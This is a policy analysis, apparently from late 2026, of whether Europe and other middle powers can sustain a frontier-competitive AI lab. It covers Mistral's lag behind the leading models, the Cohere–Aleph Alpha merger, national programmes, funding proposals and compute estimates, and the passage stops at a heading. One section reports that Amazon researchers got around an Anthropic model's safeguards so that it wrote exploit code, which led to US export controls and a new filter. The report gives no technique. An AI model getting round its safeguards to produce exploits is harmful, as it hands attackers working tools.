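# Can Europe or Other Middle Powers Sustain a Frontier-Competitive AI Lab?

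## What a frontier lab is, and which labs the middle powers have

A small number of companies make general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Three American firms (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) make the most capable ones, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are some months behind. Europe, Canada, South Korea, Japan and the Gulf states have all invested in their own developers, with very uneven results.

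The frontier is the level of the most capable AI models at a given time. A frontier lab is an organisation that repeatedly trains models at that level or within a few months of it. Doing so once is not enough, because the level rises so quickly that a model that matches the best in spring can be well behind by winter. A lab that stays a roughly constant time behind, without trying to lead, is a fast follower. All these labs make foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, trained from scratch, on which other people build applications. Some labs keep the trained parameters (the numbers set during training) to themselves and sell access to the models over the internet. Others publish the parameters for anyone to download and run, and these models are called open-weight models.

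A middle power is any country or bloc other than the United States and China with the means to pursue its own AI policy, and Europe counts here as one. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment uses the term similarly, for most advanced economies outside those two countries (Goldman, 2026, *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*). Many of these governments say they want sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can run and control without another state's permission, but they disagree about whether this covers data, models, chips or all three. The disagreement matters because a German bank can control its data by running a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers without Germany gaining a lab.

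### What it takes

Training has two main stages, pretraining and post-training. Pretraining adjusts a network's parameters over trillions of fragments of text and images until the network is good at predicting what comes next. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success.

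Mistral, a Paris company and Europe's leading developer, gives an idea of the scale. It trained its newest model, Large 4, on what Mistral gives as 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, puts the run at roughly two months. That is some 5.5 million chip-hours. If the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed, the total comes to between 2 and 4 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, depending on numerical precision. This is a rough estimate, but it puts Large 4 near GPT-4, the OpenAI model of March 2023, for which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵. For Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, Epoch's figure is 5 × 10²⁶, though it labels that one speculative. (DeepSeek's models of 2025 took less than any of these, so the size of a single run does not settle the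 matter.)

A lab also needs chips for experiments before a training run and for serving customers afterward. It needs researchers who have done this before, and richer labs want the same people. It also needs revenue or very patient investors. A model loses much of its commercial value once competitors release better ones, so the lab has to start paying for the next model before the last one has earned back its cost.

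### Measuring the distance

The most useful yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which Epoch AI builds by combining scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. Models can then be compared even if they never took the same tests. The units are arbitrary: in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* the group fixed the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, gets 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, gets 150. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in close to a straight line, by 14 points a year. A gap in points therefore converts into a gap in time:

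months behind = gap in points ÷ 14 × 12

Mistral's newest model with an ECI score, Medium 3.5 from April 2026, scored 142.5. The record in late 2026 is 174, which Epoch reported for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in its 11 November newsletter. The gap is 31.5 points, or 27 months.

That number probably overstates Mistral's problem. Fable 5.2 sits about six points above Epoch's trend line, and by November Medium 3.5 was half a year old. A fairer method is to take each Mistral model on the day it came out and ask how long before that the best model in the world had reached the same score. Epoch's table of September 2026 scores eleven Mistral models, and these are the four that set a new high for the company from July 2024 on:

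| Mistral model | Released | ECI | First model to reach that score | Months behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large 2 | July 2024 | 127.5 | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 3–4 |
| Large 2 (update) | November 2024 | 128.8 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 6 |
| Medium 3 | May 2025 | 135.3 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 8 |
| Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 142.5 | o1, December 2024 | 16 |

Mistral's first Large model, in February 2024, had scored only 121, a level that GPT-4 passed in March 2023. On these figures, Mistral came close to the frontier in mid-2024 and then lost ground for nearly two years. The early rows are imprecise, since the margin of error on the July version of Large 2 allows a lag of anywhere from one to 16 months. The last two rows are more precise. Medium 3.5 is 12 to 16 months behind across its whole 90% interval, compared with about 8 months for Medium 3. Epoch also re-estimates its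 scores as new tests come in (Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3* puts that model at 133, not 135). Neither Medium model was the largest that Mistral could build, and its flagship of December 2025, Large 3, has no entry.

For comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In early 2026, it put the best open-weight models four months, or eight points, behind the best closed ones. The formula above would convert eight points to seven months rather than four, which is another reason to treat the figure of 27 with caution.

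Large 4 came out in October 2026, too late for Epoch's September table. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, lists its score as 26.0 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. The index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Its points can't be readily converted into months, because Artificial Analysis has revised the index several times and there is no steady trend. But the model's rank gives some indication of the gap. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reports that Large 4 was the best model from outside the United States and China, behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has an ECI of 157, a level that the best American model passed in March 2026. If Large 4 would score no higher than Kimi K3, it was at least seven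 months behind at release. That could still be a large recovery from a gap of 16 months.

No lab controlled by a middle power meets the definition of a frontier lab at the end of 2026, though Mistral comes nearest. Google DeepMind doesn't count because it has belonged to Google since 2014, although it was founded in London in 2010 and still has its headquarters there. Its Gemini 3 Pro had the highest ECI score of any model when it came out in November 2025. Epoch AI has been inconsistent about which country it credits for DeepMind's models. It wrote that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, but in the accompanying data it credited DeepMind's models to both the United States and the United Kingdom. In a later dataset it credited them to the United States alone. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists the United Kingdom first in its entry for Gemini 3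 Pro.

DeepMind can reasonably be classed as European or American, depending on the question. It is good evidence that world-class researchers can do frontier work in Europe. But when assessing whether a European government could count on a model in a dispute with Washington, DeepMind is an American lab with a large British office, because its parent company decides what it trains, where the parameters are stored and who may use them.

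### Mistral

Arthur Mensch, who had worked at DeepMind in Paris, founded Mistral in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta. Over the next 14 months, three American venture firms led funding rounds for the company. Lightspeed led a €105 million seed round in June 2023, before Mistral had a product, at a valuation of about €240 million. Andreessen Horowitz led a €385 million round that December at around $2 billion, and General Catalyst led a €600 million round, part of it debt, in June 2024 at around $6 billion.

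The next two lead investors were industrial companies. ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips, led a round in September 2025 and agreed to use Mistral's AI in its products and research. Goldman puts that round at $2 billion and the valuation at $14 billion. A year later Samsung Electronics led a €3 billion round at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* describes it as the largest equity round ever raised by a European technology company. According to Euronews' *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (2026), the valuation nearly doubled. The Scaleup Europe Fund, a European growth fund, was one of two co-leads. The state of Luxembourg and funds managed by BlackRock also invested, and Nvidia, already a shareholder, invested again. The five rounds total about €5.8 billion.

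Mistral's revenue is less certain. Machine Herald (2026), a site with AI-written articles, reports that Mensch told TechCrunch the company was on track to pass $1 billion in annual recurring revenue during 2026. This measure projects the current rate of subscription income over a full year, so for a growing company it exceeds the money actually received. A founder's forecast is also weak evidence. Mistral counts more than 125 large companies as customers, including Airbus and HSBC, and operates in 20 countries.

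Mistral began as a developer of small, efficient open-weight models and released the first, Mistral 7B, in September 2023. In June 2025 it announced a cloud business with Nvidia. It now also rents out computing capacity for training and running models, and offers a service called Forge that clients use to train their own. The cloud business and the lab share equipment. Mistral trained Large 4 in its own European data centres and serves it from the same machines, and it promises customers a European version that depends on no other digital service provider. Renting out capacity is a sensible hedge for Mistral because the income does not depend on having the best model, but the company has to divide its chips between paying customers and its next training run.

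Large 4 is the strongest evidence so far of what Mistral can do. It has about a trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them on any given fragment of text, which keeps running costs down. Mistral launched a preview on 6 October 2026 and published the parameters at the end of the month, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning. The extra training raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, from 28% to 41%, which Mistral says is the best of any open-weight model. On Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, Large 4 roughly ties with GLM-5.3, the leading open model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, while using about half as many tokens (the units of text that a model produces and customers pay for). It does less well against the frontier. Graders who compared pieces of code without knowing which model wrote them preferred Large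 4 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 only 22% of the time.

Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, reviews Mistral's claims about Large 4 one by one and places the model mid-pack. He notes that Mistral's claim to outperform every open-weight model from the United States or Europe leaves out the strongest ones, which are Chinese. He is also wary of the headline cybersecurity result. Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test that involves reproducing a real software flaw and then patching it. Several leading closed models score near zero because they refuse the task, so the test partly measures willingness to do it. Mistral replies that defenders need a model that does not refuse. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, describes the intended buyers as businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI.

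Any company that wants to offer Mistral's Large 4 as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral. When Large 3 came out, Liesenfeld (2025) of the European Open Source AI Index accused Mistral of "open-washing" because it had published the parameters but kept the training data secret, which in his view rules out proper testing for legal compliance. The secrecy matters less for sovereignty, because a government that holds the parameters can keep running the model whatever happens to Mistral, though it could not rebuild the model from scratch.

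### Aleph Alpha and Cohere

Jonas Andrulis founded Germany's candidate, Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg in 2019, four years before Mistral started. For a while the German press treated it as the country's answer to OpenAI. In November 2023 it announced a funding round of more than $500 million from the Schwarz Group (the retailer behind Lidl), Bosch, SAP and others. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* notes that part of that sum was commitments to research, business and licences rather than equity.

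Within a year the company had given up on foundation models. Hemmadi (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to merge in sovereign AI push*, dates the retreat to mid-2024. That September, Aleph Alpha publicly presented itself as the maker of PhariaAI, an "operating system" for AI that let customers plug in other companies' models. Andrulis argued that building a purely European language model no longer worked as a business. He lost his position as chief executive in October 2025, as the Schwarz Group's influence grew, and had left the company by early 2026.

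The Decoder blames slow governments for much of what happened to Aleph Alpha. It says they ignored early calls for a European alternative, and that the American labs had divided up the market by the time Berlin and Brussels acted. On that reading, the company's sale to a foreign buyer exposed Europe's dependence. Mistral's record is hard to reconcile with this explanation, since it started four years later in the same slow-moving Europe and raised many times more money. Aleph Alpha is also weak evidence of what a well-funded German lab would have achieved, because Germany never had one.

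The foreign buyer was Cohere, a Toronto company founded in 2019 by former Google researchers. It trains its own foundation models for businesses. Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their merger on 24 April 2026, with the support of both governments. The deal valued the combined company at roughly $20 billion, nearly three times Cohere's valuation in September 2025. The Schwarz Group committed $600 million to the next funding round and will host some of the technology on its cloud. Aleph Alpha's shareholders were to get about 10% of the company, and Hemmadi reports that Cohere will remain Canadian-owned. When the deal was announced, the regulators and Aleph Alpha's shareholders still had to approve it.

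Germany's digital ministry plans to act as an anchor customer, which may be worth more to Cohere than the investment. Cohere's annual recurring revenue reportedly reached $240 million in 2025, a small base to pay for frontier training. Goldman writes that the company has struggled to keep pace with the American leaders. Epoch's September 2026 table includes no Cohere model, so the company's lag in months is unknown.

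### South Korea, the Gulf and Japan

South Korea has taken the most direct approach by running a state competition to build a national foundation model. In August 2025 the science ministry picked five teams, gave them access to chips, and set them a target of 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. In the first elimination round, in January 2026, LG's K-EXAONE did best. The ministry dropped two teams, including one from Naver, the country's largest internet company, which had drawn criticism for using a component from Alibaba's Qwen.

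The United Arab Emirates started early, when the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research body in Abu Dhabi, released the open-weight Falcon-180B in September 2023. Epoch AI scores it at 112, about level with the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. The newest Falcon in Epoch's table, a much smaller model from May 2024, scores 109. The best model in the world had reached 129 by then. The country is now betting more heavily on infrastructure through the Abu Dhabi company G42, which is building a very large data-centre campus with OpenAI as a principal user.

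Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up Humain in May 2025 to work on everything from data centres to models. Humain's ALLaM models focus on Arabic. The company has also announced a partnership with Mistral, its French counterpart.

Japan spreads its money more thinly, through a programme called GENIAC that began in 2024. The economy ministry subsidises computing time for many companies and universities, many of them working on models for Japanese or for a single industry. Former Google researchers founded Sakana AI, the country's best-known AI start-up, in Tokyo in 2023. It made its name with methods for merging and steering models that other labs had already trained. These methods take far less computing power than pretraining, but they depend on other labs continuing to publish good models.

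## The case for building a lab, and the case for relying on others' models

Sakana does good work on top of models that other labs train, but people disagree about whether a country should settle for that. Some want governments to back a company such as Mistral until it catches up. Others think only a project that several governments fund together could reach the frontier. A third group would use foreign models and bargain over the terms. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral-Chef*, calls this the more popular view in EU politics at the moment. Much of the disagreement comes from different predictions about whether the US government will let foreigners keep using the best American models and whether a lab that starts behind can stay close.

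### Backing a champion

Mensch made his fullest case for a European champion under oath, before a French parliamentary inquiry on 12 May 2026. According to the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he conceded at the outset that Europe cannot compete without foreign suppliers. He wants Europe to gain leverage by making some of its own digital services and exporting a few, because if it imports them all from the United States, it has nothing to withhold in a dispute.

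He also made an economic argument. Mistral's own use of AI costs the equivalent of 10% of its payroll. If all of Europe reached that level in three or four years, the bill would be about €1 trillion a year. Without European suppliers, that money would pay for research elsewhere. Hosting American data centres would not help much, because electricity is only about a tenth of the cost of an AI service.

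These numbers are shaky. Mistral's engineers no longer write code by hand, so the company's spending is a poor guide to what a hospital or a steelworks will need. Later in the hearing, Mensch put the European total at €8 trillion a year, based on €10,000 per person for 400 million people, but those figures multiply to €4 trillion. The argument about leverage doesn't depend on these numbers.

Mensch's deadline depends on his forecast that American companies, which can afford to build ahead of demand, will take most of France's spare electricity within two years. That spare power averages about nine gigawatts, and once most of it is taken, newcomers would have to wait for new power stations. He told the inquiry that Europe risked becoming a vassal state, and his remedy is public purchasing. He estimates that governments account for nearly half of Europe's GDP, but they provide only about 20%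 of Mistral's software revenue.

In October 2026 Mensch returned to the subject in "Build or surrender", an essay arguing against leaving frontier models to others the way Europe left internet platforms to American companies. European businesses now pay American cloud and software suppliers more than €260 billion a year, according to the essay's figures in Huxiu's *造，还是投降？* (2026). The internet ran on open protocols that nobody owned, but the owner of a model can raise its price, restrict its use or withdraw it. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, agrees that Europe needs its own models.

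Mensch is less convincing on how soon Mistral will catch up. In June he admitted that it did not yet have the best language models. By October he was saying that it would catch the American giants within months, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). Large 4 was probably at least seven months behind at release. To close a seven-month gap in six months, Mistral would have to make 13 months' worth of progress in that time, more than twice the pace of the frontier. Mistral also has a commercial problem at home. Huxiu reports that one customer replaced Mistral's models with Chinese open-weight ones, running on European servers, and halved its costs.

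France has gone furthest in backing a champion. According to FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026), Emmanuel Macron has made Mistral the standard-bearer of French innovation. In February 2025 he announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in AI in France, much of it foreign. Abu Dhabi's MGX is a lead investor in Campus IA, a roughly 1.5-gigawatt site near Paris in which Mistral has only a very small stake. The French state helps Mistral more directly as a customer. The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals* lists a five-year deal covering the country's nuclear operations and a pledge to give every civil servant a Mistral-powered assistant.

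Nvidia encourages governments to think this way. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a summit in Dubai in February 2024 that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence, because AI encodes a society's language, history and culture. Nvidia sells the equipment for this, and in August 2025 it told investors to expect more than $20 billion from sovereign AI that financial year. Huang's self-interest doesn't make him wrong about culture or control, but his advice is mostly about owning computing capacity, and the United Arab Emirates still has no frontier lab despite buying a great deal of it.

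### Pooling public money

The usual model for a joint public project is CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that European states built together because none could afford it alone. CLAIRE, a network of AI researchers, began asking for a "CERN for AI" in 2018. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised in July 2024 to pool AI research in a similar way.

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, argues that countries could share the cost of training a model and then each run it on their own machines. Training a model, like writing a book, costs the same however many people use the result, while running it is more like printing copies. The essay also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who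 left for California years ago, so it is a better guide to how many researchers a project might attract back than to how many it could hire immediately. The essay's claim that Mistral matched leading models on less money fits the company's position in mid-2024 better than its record since.

The final training run is also only part of the bill. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, tried to price everything else a frontier lab needs, including experiments, staff and the AI agents that now do much of a lab's work. He arrived at about $500 billion over four years, most of it from national treasuries:

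| Item | What the money buys | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class, drawing 5–6 gigawatts | 275–300 |
| Political support | Energy subsidies, payments to host regions, compensation for people who lose out | 80 |
| Staff | Seven founders, 150 senior researchers, some 3,000 others, and the shares they give up by leaving their old employers | 65 |
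| Existing companies | Roughly half of the members' AI sector | 25 |
| Temporary computing | Rented chips and converted public supercomputers | 25 |
| Energy | Running costs, grid improvements and generation | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents | Access for the first 18 months | 3 |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht warns that his numbers for chips and data centres might be off by a lot, though he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude. At least one sum for staff looks too high. He allows $10 billion for senior researchers, but at $5–8 million a year each, their pay over four years comes to $3–5 billion. An error of that size makes little difference to the total, more than half of which is for chips and buildings.

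The cost, spread over four years, is roughly half a percent of the combined GDP of the EU, Canada and Australia, the members Leicht thinks could come together at short notice. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, given their security ties to Washington. The governments would own the lab, as they did with Airbus, but it would operate like a private company. It would absorb teams from Mistral and Cohere without keeping those companies' structures, because top researchers see them as failed players. If all went well, it might deploy a frontier model about two years after launch. Nvidia would have to keep selling it chips, and Leicht hopes the company's wish for many buyers would help persuade the White House to allow the sales.

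Leicht doesn't expect any of this to happen, because it would require the most cautious governments in the world to stake their finances on a technical bet they still regard as speculative. In *Import Imperatives*, he advises securing several overlapping deals for access to the best models and keeping some home-grown capability below the frontier.

Leicht is just as sceptical of the obvious compromise, a cheaper fast follower. If the United States restricts access to its best models and they prove decisive, a second-best model will not be enough, and a follower will struggle to imitate systems it cannot use. If the United States keeps selling access, countries can import better models than the follower makes. Leicht would still welcome followers that ordinary economic policy can produce, because they weaken the bargaining position of American suppliers and suit work that involves sensitive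 data but does not need the best model.

### Adopting, adapting and bargaining

Von der Leyen has since moved away from her 2024 promise. In September 2026, according to Huxiu, she told the European Parliament that Europe could gain enormously from AI without developing frontier technology. Max Junestrand, whose Swedish company Legora sells AI tools to lawyers, calls a competitive European frontier lab unrealistic and thinks Europe's opportunity is in building applications on models bought from others. Junestrand's company buys models and Mensch's sells them, so each man has a commercial interest in the approach he recommends.

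The economist Luis Garicano, who has no company to promote, has made the same case, arguing that Europe should accept that it will not compete at the frontier and put its effort into spreading AI through the economy. This plan leaves Europe with nothing to fall back on if the supply of models stops. *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) proposes a fallback called AI latency. Japan has no nuclear weapons, but it has the plutonium and the industry to make them fairly quickly. Europe could similarly keep the people, data and chips needed to produce a "good enough" model in a crisis. In normal times, a permanent lab would adapt open-weight models, and governments would practise switching between suppliers. The participating countries would also agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, much as NATO members have agreed to treat an attack on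 one as an attack on all.

The proposal is far cheaper than Leicht's, but it assumes a crisis would last long enough for the surge to matter. Mistral's training run for Large 4 took about two months on machines it already had. In a shorter interruption, a model already installed on a government's own servers would be more useful than the capacity to train one. The proposal also relies on other countries to keep publishing strong open-weight models, and the strongest are now Chinese.

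Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends focusing on robotics and industrial AI, particularly in hospitals, power grids and railways, where buyers care who controls the system and under which country's law. Chinese open-weight models have weakened the commercial case for building another general-purpose model. The paper's main example is Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors, but its planned cluster would use about 27,500 Nvidia chips and so remain exposed to American law. The paper estimates that a credible effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, the same order of magnitude as Leicht's moonshot. Existing European and national instruments can provide only tens of billions.

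Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) offers governments several strategies. They can specialise in one link of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has with ASML, or align with a superpower, as the Emirates have with the United States. They can also share resources with one another or hedge by using several suppliers. The paper states that the EU will not become a frontier leader.

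Chatham House is more ambivalent about Britain. It treats the sale of DeepMind to Google in 2014 as a major strategic loss and writes that a single British-founded frontier lab could make all the difference to the country's prospects. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open-source AI critical for middle powers’ global standing* (2026) argues instead that Britain doesn't need its own ChatGPT and should focus on open-source AI. British politicians have lately leaned towards building. In June 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called AI capability the central question for national defence. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, complained that Britain had put safety regulation ahead of competitive capacity.

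Two prominent engineers had this argument about India earlier. Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded the software company Infosys and led the creation of India's digital identity system, said in 2024 that India should leave large models to Silicon Valley and build small, useful ones for its own languages and services. Aravind Srinivas, the Indian-born head of the American AI search company Perplexity, replied in January 2025 that Nilekani was wrong to steer Indians away from learning to train models. DeepSeek had just shown how much a lab could do on a modest budget, and Srinivas wanted India to do the same in AI as its space agency had done with low-cost rockets. India's $1.25 billion AI strategy includes home-grown models, which is part of what Srinivas wanted. Leicht's project would cost 400 times as much as that strategy.

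### Can anyone rely on American access?

The best evidence on this comes from June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released its newest model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected partners working on cyber defence. Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. When the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls. On 12 June Anthropic received an order to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

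Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the reasons for the order, but the company complied. It later found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws.

Allied governments reacted within days. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, warned on 14 June about relying too heavily on a few American providers (Fortune, 2026). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the order as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) collected similar reactions from Britain, Finland and Germany, including a proposal by the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky that the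 EU pool its computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Macron, however, looked for a way to get the American models back, leading talks at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June on supplying them through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

On 26 June the US government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, adds that the company promised to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Fable 5 began to return worldwide on 1 July.

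Mensch said AI was about to become what oil had been in the 20th century, the main source of leverage and power. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the French inquiry, said the order proved the existence of an American "kill switch". The privacy association IAPP published the opposite reading, that the order was a badly governed security decision and not a weapon aimed at Europe. Fortune (2026) suggested that the target may have been Anthropic itself, which Donald Trump had attacked before. Leicht agrees that foreigners were not the target and finds this more worrying, because it means Washington can cut off its allies without thinking about them. He is right that the motive makes little difference to a customer, since a hospital would lose access to the model whatever the reason.

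But the damage was limited, and it is not obvious that a European lab would have reduced it. All of Anthropic's older models stayed online, as did its competitors' models. Mistral's best model with an ECI score at the time had been about 16 months behind the frontier when it was released, so most people who lost Fable 5 would have done better with Anthropic's previous model than with any European one. Buying from several American companies does not fully protect users either. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to vetted partners.

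The episode also shows that Leicht's case against fast followers overlooks temporary interruptions. It treats access as either locked or open, but in June access closed for 18 days and then reopened. A good open-weight model on local servers would be useful during such an interruption, even if it were some months behind. It would be much less useful if Washington kept the best models to itself for years, and one reversed order is weak evidence about how likely that is.

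### Does a lead compound?

Even a large budget may not keep a follower close if AI speeds up AI research. Leicht argues that the leading labs use their best models for research, often before anyone else has access to them. Better agents help build a better model, which in turn provides better agents, so a lab with weaker agents falls further behind with each round. Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival models.

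Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, Infobae reported. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. That estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

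None of these figures measures how much faster the research goes. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real effect could be smaller if researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments to run, or larger if agents try ideas that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The lab attributed one unusually strong model to more computing power and investment. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview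 published on 29 November that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless something changed that autumn or he was using a looser standard.

Followers also use agents, and Mensch told the French inquiry that they had doubled Mistral's productivity in six months. The followers' disadvantage depends on how much better the leaders' private agents are than the ones a follower can buy or build, and no lab has published that comparison. Chinese developers have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, which shows that followers could keep up under the old conditions. Most of that record predates the jump in Claude's share of Anthropic's work, so it can't yet show whether the conditions have changed. Either way, agents run on the same scarce chips that a lab needs for training, so a follower with few chips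 has to divide them between the two.

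## How large the gap in computing power is, and whether it can be closed

All the AI chips in Europe together probably provide less computing power than OpenAI uses. Estimates of the gap differ by about a factor of ten, mostly because researchers count different things. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip in 8-bit arithmetic. A newer Blackwell chip counts as a little over two H100s. The unit ignores differences in memory and networking, so it is only a rough guide to real performance, as Epoch AI notes.

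### Counting the chips

The lowest figures come from the research organisation RAND. Its paper *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) puts Europe's operational capacity at the start of 2026 at about 123,000 H100-equivalents, against roughly 1.4 million in the United States. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, nearly all of it rented. That is more than RAND's figure for the whole United States, so the two figures can't both be complete counts.

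RAND's estimate of American computing power is almost certainly too low. Epoch estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by then, of which 12 to 16 million were running. If 72% of those running were in the United States, the American share in Epoch's trade data, the country had about 9 to 12 million. RAND's total is only 12–16% of that, about what one would expect from adding up publicly documented clusters, because lists of sites miss a great deal of computing power. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch's own list of more than 60 very large sites, some still under construction, equals only 27% of the world's deployed compute.

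The ratio of American to European computing power is more reliable than either total. By RAND's figures, the United States has 11 times as much as Europe. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), which accompanies a scenario about Europe's decline, instead adds up the electrical capacity of known European AI sites and puts Europe's share at about 5% of the world total. The American share is 72%, which makes the ratio 14 to one.

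Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to show that 72% of chips since 2022 have ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Europe, Japan, the Gulf and the rest of the world share the remaining 18%. The American share is still growing, and the United States accounted for 78% of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

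Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts computing power by owner rather than location. It finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI compute, while Chinese companies own just over 5%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and puts the Chinese share at an eighth.

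| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andersson Lipcsey and Negele | Operational capacity, early 2026 | 1.4 million | – | 123,000 |
| Europe 2031 | Electrical capacity of AI sites, 2026 | about 80% | 11% | 5% |
| Epoch AI, trade data | Where chips ended up since 2022 | 72% | 10% | part of the other 18% |
| Epoch AI, owners | Who owns the chips, end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies) | 5% | – |
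| ChinaTalk | What Chinese users can reach | – | about 12% | – |

OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents were 10–15% of the world's running compute, and Europe's share is 5%. Europe therefore has between a third and a half as much as OpenAI, or about 570,000 to 850,000 H100-equivalents. The gap is smaller when measured in electricity, because OpenAI's chips are newer than average. At the same 5% share, Europe has 1.5 of the world's 30 gigawatts, compared with OpenAI's 1.9.

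A frontier lab doesn't necessarily need as much computing power as OpenAI. Anthropic, which now holds the record on the capabilities index, had about two-thirds as much at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Anthropic at 1.19 million H100-equivalents at that time, Google DeepMind at 1.58 million, Meta's lab at about 1 million and Elon Musk's xAI at 615,000. But even a lab with as much computing power as xAI would need most of the AI chips in Europe, and those chips already have owners and customers. Mistral trained its Large 4 model on 3,800 chips, equivalent to about 9,000 H100s.

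A European lab could also rent chips abroad, as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies, but the obstacle would be price. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for one of xAI's data centres (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of another. Mistral has raised about €5.8 billion in total, which would cover less than half a year of that rent. Renting in America would also leave the lab's machines subject to US government orders, so it suits a country that wants a competitive company better than a country that wants independence.

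### Will the gap narrow?

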